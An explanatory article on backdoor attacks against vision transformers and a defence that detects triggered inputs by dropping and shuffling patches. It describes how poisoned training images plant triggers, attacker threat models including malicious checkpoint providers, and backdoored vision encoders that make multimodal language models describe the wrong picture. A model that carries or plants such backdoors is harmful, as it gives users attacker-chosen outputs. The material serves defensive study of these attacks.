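# Detecting backdoored inputs to vision transformers by dropping and shuffling image patches

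## What is a backdoored vision transformer, and what can a defender test at inference time?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. The standard case is an image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker picks one label, the target class, and the trigger makes the model assign that label to any picture. One family of defences leaves the model unchanged and tests each picture as it arrives. The defender makes copies of the picture, removes, covers or rearranges pieces of them, and checks whether the model's answer changes. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) builds such a test on a distinctive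 property of vision transformers (ViTs), which are image models that divide a picture into square patches and relate the patches to one another.

### The attack

Suppose someone trains a model to sort small photographs into ten classes, including cats and trucks, using pictures from a third party. The third party pastes a small coloured square into the bottom right corner of a few per cent of the pictures and relabels all of those as trucks. The model learns the ten classes, but it also learns that the square means "truck", so it labels a photo of a cat correctly until the square is added to the corner, and then it labels the photo "truck".

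Doan and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset, poisoning less than 10% of the training pictures. Their ViT still labelled 98.93% of the untouched test pictures correctly, and it assigned 98.47% of the pictures with the trigger to the target class. A buyer who measures such a model's accuracy on held-out pictures finds nothing wrong, because none of those pictures contains the trigger.

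Backdoor attacks predate ViTs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to misclassify a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign, while lowering accuracy on ordinary signs by less than one percentage point. They then retrained a backdoored classifier for American signs to recognise Swedish ones. The backdoor survived retraining, and accuracy on the Swedish signs fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

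Triggers come in two families. A localized trigger, such as the square or the Post-it note, occupies a small region (many papers call it "patch-based", which invites confusion with the patches of a ViT). A blended trigger spreads faintly over the whole picture, like the reflection of another scene in a window pane. One formula covers both:

$$x' = x \circ (1 - m) + \Delta \circ m$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For the square, $m$ is 1 inside the corner region and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern replaces only a few pixels. For a reflection, $m$ is small but positive everywhere. Some image-wide triggers do not fit the formula because they add no pattern. WaNet, which Doan and colleagues tested, instead warps the picture slightly. It counts as a blended trigger here because it also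 leaves no single region for a defender to find and cover.

Studies of detectors assume two different kinds of attacker. The weaker one, in the set-up of Doan and colleagues, can slip altered pictures into the training set but cannot change the model's architecture, the training settings or the software that later runs the model. The stronger one, assumed by Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) in *PASTA*, is a malicious provider who controls the architecture, weights and training process and releases the model as open source. This provider can adjust the trigger and the weights to each other during training, and can add other training goals, such as making the model look normal to a known defence. Catching the weaker attacker therefore does not show that a detector can catch the stronger one. Both attackers still need someone to present a picture containing the trigger to the deployed model.

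### How a vision transformer processes an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the ViT by applying the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to pictures with as few changes as possible. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16. The number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196,$$

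a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix $E$, the linear projection, which gives one vector per patch. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, that vector also has 768 entries.

Two additions follow. The model puts one extra learned vector, the classification token, in front of the 196 patch vectors. It then adds to each of the 197 vectors a learned position embedding, which marks where in the sequence that vector stands:

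$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the model learns this layout during training. Patches that are close together end up with similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-Base, whose main operation is self-attention. From each vector the layer computes three shorter ones, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and combines them:

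$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{SA}(z) = Av$$

To update the vector of one patch, the layer takes the dot product of that patch's query with the key of every vector in the sequence, including its own. A large product means a strong match. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$, where $D_h$ is the number of entries in the query, keeps the products in a moderate range, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The new vector is the sum of all 197 values, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer of ViT-Base has twelve attention heads, which do this in parallel with separate learned matrices. A small network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes the label from the classification token alone.

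Two properties of this arithmetic matter for detection. First, the classification token's row of $A$ contains one weight per patch, so anyone with access to the model's internals can see how heavily each head draws on each part of the image. Second, the attention formula does not depend on patch order. Reordering the patches reorders the outputs in the same way, and only the position embeddings tie a patch to a location. A defender who rearranges an image along the model's own patch grid therefore changes which position embedding is added to each patch but leaves the patches' contents intact.

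A convolutional network (CNN), the older kind of image model, slides small filters across the image. A 3 by 3 filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, so each output in the first layer depends on nine neighbouring pixels. A second such layer widens the view to 5 by 5. Information from opposite corners of the image meets only after many layers, or after steps that shrink the image. In a ViT, the top left and bottom right patches can exchange information in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads do attend to most of the image that early, while others stay local.

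CNNs need less training data because they assume that neighbouring pixels belong together. ViTs of the original design lack this assumption. They were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable CNNs when trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million. Training at that scale is expensive. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimated that training one large ViT on the smaller, public set of 14 million images would take about 30 days on a cloud machine with eight TPU cores, Google's specialised processors. Most users instead download a file of trained weights, called a checkpoint, and adapt it, which lets an attacker reach them by publishing a backdoored one.

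### Four measures

Two numbers describe a backdoored model, and two more describe a detector. Suppose a tester has 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images with the trigger. The triggered images should come from classes other than the target class. Otherwise, if the target is "truck", a truck that the model classifies correctly would count as a successful attack. The counts below are invented for illustration.

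| Measure | Count | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 980 with the correct label | 1,000 clean images | 98% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 970 assigned to the target class | 1,000 triggered images | 97% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 900 flagged by the detector | 1,000 triggered images | 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 50 flagged by the detector | 1,000 clean images | 5% |

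An attacker wants the first two to be high, while a defender wants a high TPR and a low FPR. Some papers, including the one by Doan and colleagues, report the true negative rate instead of the FPR. This is the share of clean images that the detector lets through, which equals 100% minus the FPR, or 95% in this example. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and a stricter threshold raises both TPR and FPR. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate clean and backdoored images perfectly, and 0.5 means that they do no better than chance.

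Even a 5% FPR can produce mostly false alarms when few images carry a trigger. If 100 of every 100,000 incoming pictures carry one, the detector in the table catches 90 of them and also flags 4,995 harmless pictures, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are real. Published tests usually include a far higher proportion of triggered images than a deployed system would probably receive. Lowering that proportion leaves the detector's true and false positive rates unchanged but reduces the share of alarms that are real.

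### What the defender has to work with

At test time, a defender has the suspect model and one incoming image, and can run the model on that image or edited copies of it as often as time allows. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) superimposes various patterns on the incoming image and examines the predicted classes. The predictions vary for an ordinary image but stay suspiciously constant for one containing the trigger, because the trigger keeps determining the predicted class. Doan and colleagues describe their detector, which drops and shuffles patches and counts label changes, as related to STRIP.

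Detectors differ in what they require beyond the model and the image, so some comparisons between them are not entirely fair. Doan and colleagues allow the defender fewer than 1,000 clean images from the same task to set the thresholds. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs 64 to 128 clean images, which may come from an unrelated collection. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method from the same group, uses none. Detectors also need different kinds of access to the model. A test that counts label changes needs only the model's predicted labels, whereas DetectViT needs the attention weights and BackdoorIDS needs the embedding, the vector that summarises the whole image.

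The defender does not have the training data, so they cannot use the many older methods that search a training set for outliers. They also do not know the trigger, its family or the target class. The test checks each new image separately and leaves the backdoor in the model. Other methods examine the whole checkpoint before deployment. *EntropyScan* (2026) aims to do this for models that handle both images and text.

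Those models are the main reason the question now extends beyond classifiers. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), developers usually build a multimodal model by attaching a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model, and for images that encoder is often a ViT such as CLIP or SigLIP. A small connecting network, the projector, converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts. Encoders have become interchangeable enough that Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined 70 of them with three language models to obtain 210 multimodal models. Their training recipe first updates the projector alone, then the projector and the language model together. Neither stage changes the encoder's weights, so a backdoor in them would remain.

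Liu and Zhang (2025) tested this route in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. They note that LLaVA and MiniGPT, two widely used open multimodal models, keep a third party's ViT frozen during training. They altered only the encoder, so that an imperceptible pattern on any picture made its output resemble that of a different picture of their choosing. The unaltered language model then fluently described the wrong picture. They report an attack success rate above 99%. Because Liu and Zhang poisoned the encoders themselves, their result shows that the attack is possible but is not evidence that anyone has used it outside a laboratory.

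An encoder can carry a backdoor even when its publisher is honest. Huang and colleagues note in the BackdoorIDS paper that an attacker can also plant poisoned images on the web, where encoder makers collect their training data. Either way, one backdoored encoder can end up in many products whose builders have neither the training data nor the trigger. Their models also answer in sentences rather than labels, so a test that counts label changes does not work on them.

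## Why do vision transformers keep classifying images with missing or shuffled patches, and do convolutional networks really do worse?

A detector that counts label changes needs clean images to react predictably when it drops or shuffles their patches. If the edits changed the label of every clean image at random, a label change would not be evidence of a trigger. In 2021 several groups found that ViTs without backdoors keep classifying clean images after edits that reduce a CNN's accuracy to chance, and Doan and colleagues later plotted the same kind of accuracy curves for backdoored models. Those early comparisons used old CNN designs, and tests with newer ones have found a much smaller gap.

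### Blanking out parts of a picture

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, ran the experiments that later studies repeat and dispute. They tested ImageNet-trained models on the dataset's 50,000 validation images, which belong to 1,000 classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1%. Their method, PatchDrop, divides each 224 by 224 image into the usual grid of 196 square patches and sets the pixels of randomly chosen patches to zero. The model still receives 196 patches, but some of them are black. They repeated each random test five times and averaged the results.

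They tested the original ViT, a variant called T2T, and DeiT, a family of ViTs trained with heavy data augmentation, meaning randomly altered copies of the training images. The main CNN they compared these with was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2016. By their count, it has 23 million parameters, about as many as the small DeiT model, DeiT-S, which has 22 million.

With half of each image blank, DeiT-S still labelled 70% of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50. With 80% blank, the best DeiT models stayed near 60%, and with 90% blank, the larger DeiT-B reached 37%. Naseer and colleagues also compared each model's features for an image before and after blanking, using the classification token for the ViTs and the last features before the output for ResNet-50. With half of the image blank, the correlation between the two sets of features was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for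 ResNet-50.

Naseer and colleagues tested whether ViTs have an unfair advantage because the holes line up with the patches into which a ViT cuts its input. They shifted the mask off the model's grid, used squares of other sizes and blanked individual pixels. The ViTs stayed ahead of ResNet-50 each time, but they did best when each hole covered whole patches. ViT-L, the largest model, with over 300 million parameters, lost a good deal of accuracy when the mask was out of line. On a coarse 4 by 4 grid, where each hole is 56 pixels wide, the gap between ViTs and CNNs shrank considerably once large parts of the image were gone. Naseer and colleagues suggest that such holes often remove every visible part of the object, leaving neither kind of model anything to classify.

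In another test they shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in one corner of a black 224 by 224 canvas. This keeps the whole scene but leaves two thirds of the input black. DeiT-S labelled 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%, so the black area itself must cause much of the CNN's loss of accuracy.

### What a hole does to a convolutional network

A CNN needs a complete rectangle of pixels because its filters slide over every position, so a removed region has to be filled with something, usually black. A filter that straddles the border of the hole combines real pixels with filler and responds strongly to an edge that does not exist in the scene. Each later layer combines that response with neighbouring ones, spreading it further into the intact part of the image. If half of the patches are blanked at random, a surviving patch away from the image margin has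 only about a 1 in 16 chance of keeping all four of its side neighbours, so nearly every surviving patch borders at least one false edge.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the name missingness bias to errors caused by how parts of an image are removed. They removed 16-pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet images, painting them black for ResNet-50 and deleting them for a small ViT. With half of the squares removed, ResNet-50 assigned a disproportionate share of the images to a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". An image covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. ResNet-50 classified one picture of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black, while the ViT classified it as "flatworm" or "sea slug".

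Jain and colleagues also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how far the wrong labels were from the original ones. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the originals, while the ViT's stayed close. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise affected ResNet-50 in much the same way. Blurring them had less effect, but a blurred region still contains information about what it shows. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes the same contrast between a ViT and ResNet-50, so the effect is well established for ResNet-50.

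This matters for a detector because a label change in such a network may be a response to the mask. If a defender blanks patches and the label changes from "truck" to "crossword puzzle", the defender learns little about the truck or whether the image contains a trigger.

### What a hole does to a vision transformer

A ViT doesn't need filler for missing patches. Jain and colleagues let the model compute its patch vectors as usual, then deleted the vectors for the unwanted patches and passed the rest to the attention layers, which accept any number of vectors. Many papers call these vectors tokens and this operation token dropping. Each remaining vector keeps its position embedding.

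The ViTs of Naseer and colleagues withstood having patches blanked, which is different from having them deleted. They withstood it because the model's first step projects each patch separately. If the holes cover whole patches, every remaining patch gets exactly the vector it would have had in the complete image, and no false edge can arise at this stage. A patch full of zeros contributes nothing to the projection $x^iE$, so its vector contains little more than its position embedding. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, found that deleting the vectors of fully masked patches barely changes a ViT's accuracy on heavily masked images. In their own tests, however, Jain and colleagues found that blanking caused much less bias in the ViT than in ResNet-50, and that deletion caused even less.

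Attention then gathers evidence from whatever remains. Let $s_j$ be the match between the classification token's query and the key of vector $j$. Its weight is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

If the defender deletes a set $D$ of patches, the sum in the denominator loses their terms, and the weight of a surviving vector becomes

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - \sum_{k \in D} a_k}.$$

If the deleted patches held 40% of the attention weight, each surviving weight grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the ratios among the surviving weights stay the same. This is exact only in the first layer, because in later layers the vectors have already mixed with each other and the ratios shift as well. Any surviving patch can contribute, regardless of its distance.

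This shows why a ViT can process an incomplete image without disruption, but to label the image correctly it also needs the remaining patches to contain enough of the object. Naseer and colleagues averaged DeiT-B's attention maps over the validation set and found that early layers attended to the whole image, including the black squares, while deeper layers concentrated on the visible parts. They attribute the robustness of ViTs to this ability to adjust which regions the model uses. The maps are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because they show only where the model attends, not whether a model without attention could do as well.

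### Why shuffling patches is the same as shuffling position embeddings

Dropping patches removes part of the image and leaves the rest in place, while shuffling them keeps every pixel but destroys the layout. Attention by itself does not use patch order, so without position embeddings, shuffling a vision transformer's input patches would not change the predicted label.

Start with a ViT that has no position embeddings. Let the rows of $Z$ be the classification token followed by the patch vectors, and let $\Pi$ be a permutation matrix that reorders the patch rows and leaves the classification token in first place. Write $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ for the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. For the shuffled input, the attention weights are

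$$A(\Pi Z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\Pi Z W_q W_k^{\top} Z^{\top} \Pi^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right) = \Pi\, A(Z)\, \Pi^{\top},$$

because softmax treats each row separately, and reordering the entries of a row merely reorders the result. The output of the layer follows:

$$\text{SA}(\Pi Z) = \Pi A(Z) \Pi^{\top} \Pi Z W_v = \Pi A(Z) Z W_v = \Pi\, \text{SA}(Z),$$

since $\Pi^{\top}\Pi$ is the identity matrix. The rest of each layer processes every vector on its own, so the same relation holds for the whole stack. The patch outputs come out in the new order, and the classification token, which $\Pi$ does not move, comes out unchanged. The label cannot change, however thoroughly somebody scrambles the patches.

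Now add the position embeddings. Let $X$ hold the classification token and the projected patches. The shuffled image enters the model as

$$\Pi X + E_{\text{pos}} = \Pi\,(X + \Pi^{\top} E_{\text{pos}}).$$

By the previous result, the outer $\Pi$ has no effect on the classification token, so the model gives the same label as it would for the original image with its position embeddings shuffled by the inverse permutation. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states this equivalence in a footnote. For example, if a dog's ear moves from the first patch to the last, the model adds the last position embedding to the ear, as it would if the ear stayed in place and the first and last embeddings were swapped.

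The equivalence holds only if the shuffled pieces consist of whole patches on the model's own grid. CNNs have no such equivalence, because every seam between two rearranged pieces creates a new edge that the filters pass over.

### How much a shuffle costs

The algebra doesn't determine how much a trained ViT relies on its position embeddings, so this has to be measured. Naseer and colleagues cut ImageNet images into grids of various sizes and shuffled the squares. DeiT models kept their accuracy better than comparable CNNs. A ViT trained without position embeddings performed reasonably well and was more stable under shuffling than one with them. The models also did better when the shuffle grid matched their own 14 by 14 grid, which left each patch whole.

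Qin and colleagues went further, shuffling patches until people could hardly recognise the pictures. ViTs still classified them far above chance, often with high confidence. They then trained a ViT-B/16, the base model with 16-pixel patches, only on shuffled images. This model reached 79.1% accuracy on normal images, about 5 percentage points below a model trained in the usual way. On ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, it scored 17 points below the usual model.

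Naseer and colleagues present insensitivity to shuffling as a strength. Qin and colleagues see it as a warning that the models depend on local cues, such as patterns within a single patch, that survive shuffling but mean little to a person and fail on unfamiliar kinds of images. The two views are compatible, but the second is more useful for detection. A clean image that keeps its label after shuffling may no longer contain anything a person would recognise, and the model may be relying on a few informative patches, much as a backdoored model relies on its trigger.

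Insensitivity to missing or shuffled patches also has limits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer architecture that processes patches in sequence and compared it with ViTs and CNNs. The comparison includes ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN that copies many design choices from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. The suffixes T, S and B stand for tiny, small and base. The table gives the percentage of images each model labelled correctly.

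| Model | Unedited | Half of the 16-pixel squares blank | Half of the 8-pixel squares blank | Shuffled in 64 pieces | Shuffled in 256 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 96.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T (CNN) | 97.2 | 70.1 | 23.9 | 63.3 | 7.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | 97.8 | 88.8 | 58.1 | 69.4 | 8.0 |
| ViT-T | 92.3 | 72.5 | 1.3 | 19.1 | 1.0 |
| ViT-S | 96.1 | 85.1 | 25.9 | 45.2 | 3.1 |
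| ViT-B | 97.5 | 89.2 | 40.0 | 55.5 | 5.0 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 97.6 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 21.1 |

These figures are higher than those of Naseer and colleagues because Malik and colleagues used 5,000 images that are easy for most models. ViT-B scores 84.4% on the full validation set and 97.5% on this subset. Malik and colleagues label the ten rows of their blanking results as running from 10% to 90%, but the first row is almost identical for both sizes of square, which makes sense only if it records unedited images. If so, the sixth row is the 50% level. A different reading would change the percentage but not the comparison between models.

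The ViT-B row shows that shuffling patches hurts the model much more than dropping them. It loses 8 points when half of the image is removed and 42 points when the whole image is cut into 64 pieces and rearranged. With 256 pieces, the model is nearly useless.

These shuffles do not isolate the effect of position, though. Cutting a 224-pixel image into an 8-by-8 grid of 64 pieces makes each piece 28 pixels wide, which does not line up with a ViT's 16-pixel patches, so 132 of the model's 196 patches contain parts of two or more pieces. With 256 pieces, each 14 pixels wide, every patch contains parts of at least four. The drop to 5% therefore reflects both lost positions and damaged patch contents. In the four-piece shuffle, the seams do match the model's grid and ViT-B still labels 95.2% of the images correctly, but that shuffle leaves most of the layout intact. A defender who shuffles should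 use the model's own grid, because otherwise the damage to patch contents will also harm clean images.

### Modern convolutional networks

In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) questioned the early comparisons because those comparisons set ViTs against CNNs with outdated designs and training methods. They reran the random blanking test on pairs of ConvNeXt and Swin models matched in size and accuracy. The two small models, for instance, have 50 million parameters each and ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.2%.

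The four older CNNs that Naseer and colleagues had tested, including ResNet-50, lost half of their accuracy when about 10% of the patches were blanked out and nearly all of it at about 40%. ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy even beyond 50%. Swin did slightly better than ConvNeXt when few patches were missing and far better when many were. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the difference between convolution and attention layers does not explain the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT. They also note that black squares imperfectly simulate real objects blocking the view, but this matters less for detection because the defender chooses to blank out the patches.

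The table supports them on blanking. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B are level when half of the 16-pixel squares are blank, and at 80% ConvNeXt-B leads by 57.7% to 50.1%. ConvNeXt-B also appears to have had less training data. Malik and colleagues suggest that ViT-B owes some of its robustness to pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k, whereas their ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on the full validation set, 83.75%, matches that of the version Ruiz and colleagues list without such pretraining. ConvNeXt also beats the ViT of the same size at every level of shuffling. When Malik and colleagues blanked out the foreground object first, ConvNeXt-B led again, by 92.6% to 85.3% at the halfway level.

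Smaller holes hurt the original ViT design most. Each 16-pixel patch consists of four 8-pixel squares, and if half of these squares are blanked at random, only about 1 patch in 16 stays whole, or about 12 of 196. Most of the others enter the model partly black. ViT-B drops to 40%, well below ConvNeXt-B at 58%, and ViT-T falls almost to chance. Swin-B stays at 88%, likely because it starts from 4-pixel patches, so an 8-pixel hole removes whole patches. ConvNeXt's first layer also works on separate 4-pixel squares, whereas the first filters of ResNet-50 overlap. If this explanation is right, part of the robustness that the early studies credited to attention comes from how a model divides up its input, but none of these studies tested that directly.

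*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes an older explanation for the weakness of CNNs. Many researchers held that CNNs recognise texture and ignore shape, and Naseer and colleagues compared them with ViTs on that basis. The 2025 paper argues that the usual test confounds the result by forcing a model to choose between conflicting shape and texture cues. Suppressing shape, texture and colour cues one at a time instead showed that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Modern training methods and newer architectures, including ConvNeXt and ViTs, reduce that reliance substantially. Dependence on local shape fits the blanking results well, since a black square destroys the contours that run through it and adds four edges of its own.

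### Training, size and pretraining

ConvNeXt changed both the architecture and the training method of older CNNs, so its success doesn't show which change helped. Experiments that hold the architecture fixed give better evidence. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches removed, and its predictions then changed far less often when they blanked parts of a test image. The same retraining made little difference to the ViT, which was already stable. Most of ResNet-50's collapse therefore comes from testing it on a kind of image that was absent from its training data.

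Training on incomplete images can make ViTs more robust to missing patches too. *PatchDropout* (2022) proposes training ViTs on random subsets of patches to save computation, and reports that these models withstand missing patches better than models trained on complete images in every case tested. Jain and colleagues saw a weaker effect, perhaps partly because they counted changed predictions rather than measuring accuracy.

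Heavy augmentation cannot be the whole cause of the ViT's greater stability. Jain and colleagues trained their standard ResNet-50 and ViT with the same random cropping and mirroring, without the heavier methods that DeiT uses, and the ViT was still much more stable. However, the optimisation settings differed between the two models.

Salman and colleagues trained both kinds of model on masked images to build a classifier that a hostile sticker cannot fool. They make 224 copies of each picture, one for each horizontal position, and black out everything except a column 19 pixels wide. The model labels every copy and the most common label wins. A sticker 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the columns, so no sticker of that size can overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. After training on such columns, ViT-S was up to 12% more accurate on them than ResNet-50. With voting, the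 ViT classified 63.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and ResNet-50 classified 51.5%. On CIFAR-10 the gap was only 2 points. The ViT kept an advantage even after both models had trained on masked images, but the two started from different checkpoints, a DeiT model and an older ResNet, so the remaining gap may partly reflect their earlier training.

Deleting masked patches also saves time. A column 19 pixels wide touches at most 42 of the 196 patches, and the ViT can skip the rest. ViT-S processed the masked copies more than ten times as fast as ResNet-50. This matters for any defence that runs a model on many edited copies of each image.

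Training data affect a model's tolerance of shuffled patches and missing patches differently. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT models and a ResNet-50 on a stylised version of ImageNet that removes local texture. The DeiT models still handled blank patches better, but they lost their advantage under shuffling, where they matched the ResNet-50 or did worse. A ViT's tolerance of missing patches seems to come more from its design, and its tolerance of shuffled patches more from the cues it learned to use in training.

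Model size affects accuracy about as much as the choice of family does. With half of the 16-pixel squares blank, ViT-T scores 17 points lower than ViT-B, and ConvNeXt-T scores 19 points lower than ConvNeXt-B.

These differences matter for a detector because they mean clean images change label more often on some models than on others. Shuffling 64 pieces lowers ViT-B's accuracy from 97.5% to 55.5%, so at least 42% of the images must have changed label. The minimum is 73% for ViT-T and about 18% for Swin-B. A threshold that separates clean from triggered images on one of these models could flag most clean images on another, so a defender has to measure how clean images behave on the checkpoint in use.

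## Why do triggers react differently from ordinary image content when patches are dropped or shuffled?

A detector works only if dropping or shuffling patches changes the labels of triggered images noticeably more or less often than those of clean images on the same model. A truck's wheels, cab and load occupy many patches, so a ViT can lose several of them and still recognize the truck. Their arrangement also carries information, since wheels belong under a cab. A localized trigger, such as a small coloured square, has all its evidence in one place, so dropping patches should disrupt it more than ordinary content. A blended trigger, such as a reflection, leaves some evidence in every patch, and that evidence may not depend on how the patches are arranged, so shuffling should disrupt it less than ordinary content.

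### Measurements on backdoored models

Doan and colleagues tested this on backdoored ViTs and on three CNNs: Vgg11, ResNet18 and BiT, a much larger relative of ResNet18. All models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) or TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes). Before any patches were dropped or shuffled, the BadNets square worked about as well on the ViT for GTSRB (96% ASR) and TinyImageNet (98% ASR) as for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was about 99% on GTSRB but only 86% on TinyImageNet.

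They then dropped a growing share of patches from images carrying the square. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly, even with almost half of the image gone, though it fell further on TinyImageNet. Its ASR dropped significantly after only a slight loss of content. The CNNs' clean accuracy fell much more than the ViT's, while their backdoors survived the drops better. The ViT therefore had the wider gap between clean accuracy and ASR, and a detector needs such a gap.

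In several of the CNN experiments, the ASR suddenly rose again as more patches were dropped. Doan and colleagues suggest that CNNs, and the backdoors in them, rely on smaller regions of the image than ViTs do. Another explanation is bias in how the network classifies blanked images. Jain and colleagues found that heavily blanked images push ResNet-50 towards a few classes. If the target class is one of them, the ASR rises whether or not the trigger is still in the image. Counting how many clean, blanked images are classified as the target class would distinguish the two explanations.

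Doan and colleagues tested two blended triggers, ReFool, which adds a faint reflection, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. Dropping patches did not consistently separate ViTs from CNNs, although the ViTs kept more of both their clean accuracy and their ASR. They attribute the weak effect to the trigger being spread over the whole pixel space, so much of it remains after patches are dropped. Shuffling patches significantly lowered the ViT's clean accuracy but only slightly lowered its ASR, across all three datasets and a range of patch sizes. The gap between clean accuracy and ASR was smaller in the CNNs, and in some cases, such as Vgg11, it nearly disappeared.

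These curves can be used to estimate how often dropping patches changes an image's label. If a random drop lowers the ASR from 98% to 60%, then about 39% of random drops move the label away from the target class, averaged over the images on which the trigger worked. This ignores the few images that the drop moves into the target class. For clean images, lost accuracy gives only a lower limit on label changes, because an image can move from one wrong label to another.

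### How often a random drop hits the trigger

Part of the fall in ASR under dropping is simple geometry. Take a grid of 8 by 8 cells, a trigger that sits inside one of them, and a defender who drops 6 cells at random. The chance that the trigger's cell is among them is

$$\frac{6}{64} \approx 9.4\%.$$

Now repeat the drop 20 times on copies of the same image, an arbitrary number chosen for illustration. The expected number of hits is 20 × 0.094, or about 1.9. The chance that all 20 trials miss the trigger is

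$$\left(1 - \frac{6}{64}\right)^{20} \approx 0.14.$$

So about one triggered image in seven would show no label change. Getting that share below 1% takes 47 trials. If each trial drops 16 cells instead of 6, 20 trials are enough, but each one removes a quarter of the picture and so disturbs more clean images.

This calculation treats a hit and a label change as the same event. It assumes that the defender picks cells uniformly and independently in each trial, that the trigger lies wholly within one cell, that removing the trigger always changes the label from the target class to another, and that removing any other cell never does.

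The second assumption is fragile. A square that straddles the point where four cells meet gives a random drop four chances to damage it. For a trigger that touches $k$ of $L$ cells, with $M$ cells dropped, the chances of losing at least one of its cells and of losing all of them are

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{L-k}{M}}{\binom{L}{M}}, \qquad P_{\text{all}} = \frac{\binom{L-k}{M-k}}{\binom{L}{M}}.$$

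With $k = 4$, $L = 64$ and $M = 6$, the chance of dropping at least one trigger piece is 33%, and the chance of dropping all four is about 1 in 42,000. If the trigger needs all four pieces, the expected number of label changes in 20 trials rises to 6.6, from 1.9 for a single-patch trigger. If any one piece is enough, the defender will almost never see a label change.

### What the hit rate leaves unexplained

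If a trigger occupies one cell and only its removal matters, the ASR should fall in proportion to the share of cells dropped, or by about 10 points when 10% are dropped. Doan and colleagues describe a steeper early fall for ViTs, which must have another cause. A trigger that spans four cells and works only when all four remain could produce it, since dropping 10% of the cells would then lower the ASR by about a third. However, their BadNets square sits in the bottom right corner, so a coarse grid would probably contain it in one cell.

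The comparison with CNNs is a stronger reason to doubt that geometry is the whole explanation. For the same trigger square and patch grid, random drops hit the trigger equally often whichever model processes the image. If only those hits mattered, ASR would fall equally for the ViT and the CNN, but it fell more for the ViT. The difference may come partly from CNNs responding to fragments of a half-removed trigger or from damaged images being misclassified as the target class, and partly from the ViT's backdoor depending on the rest of the image.

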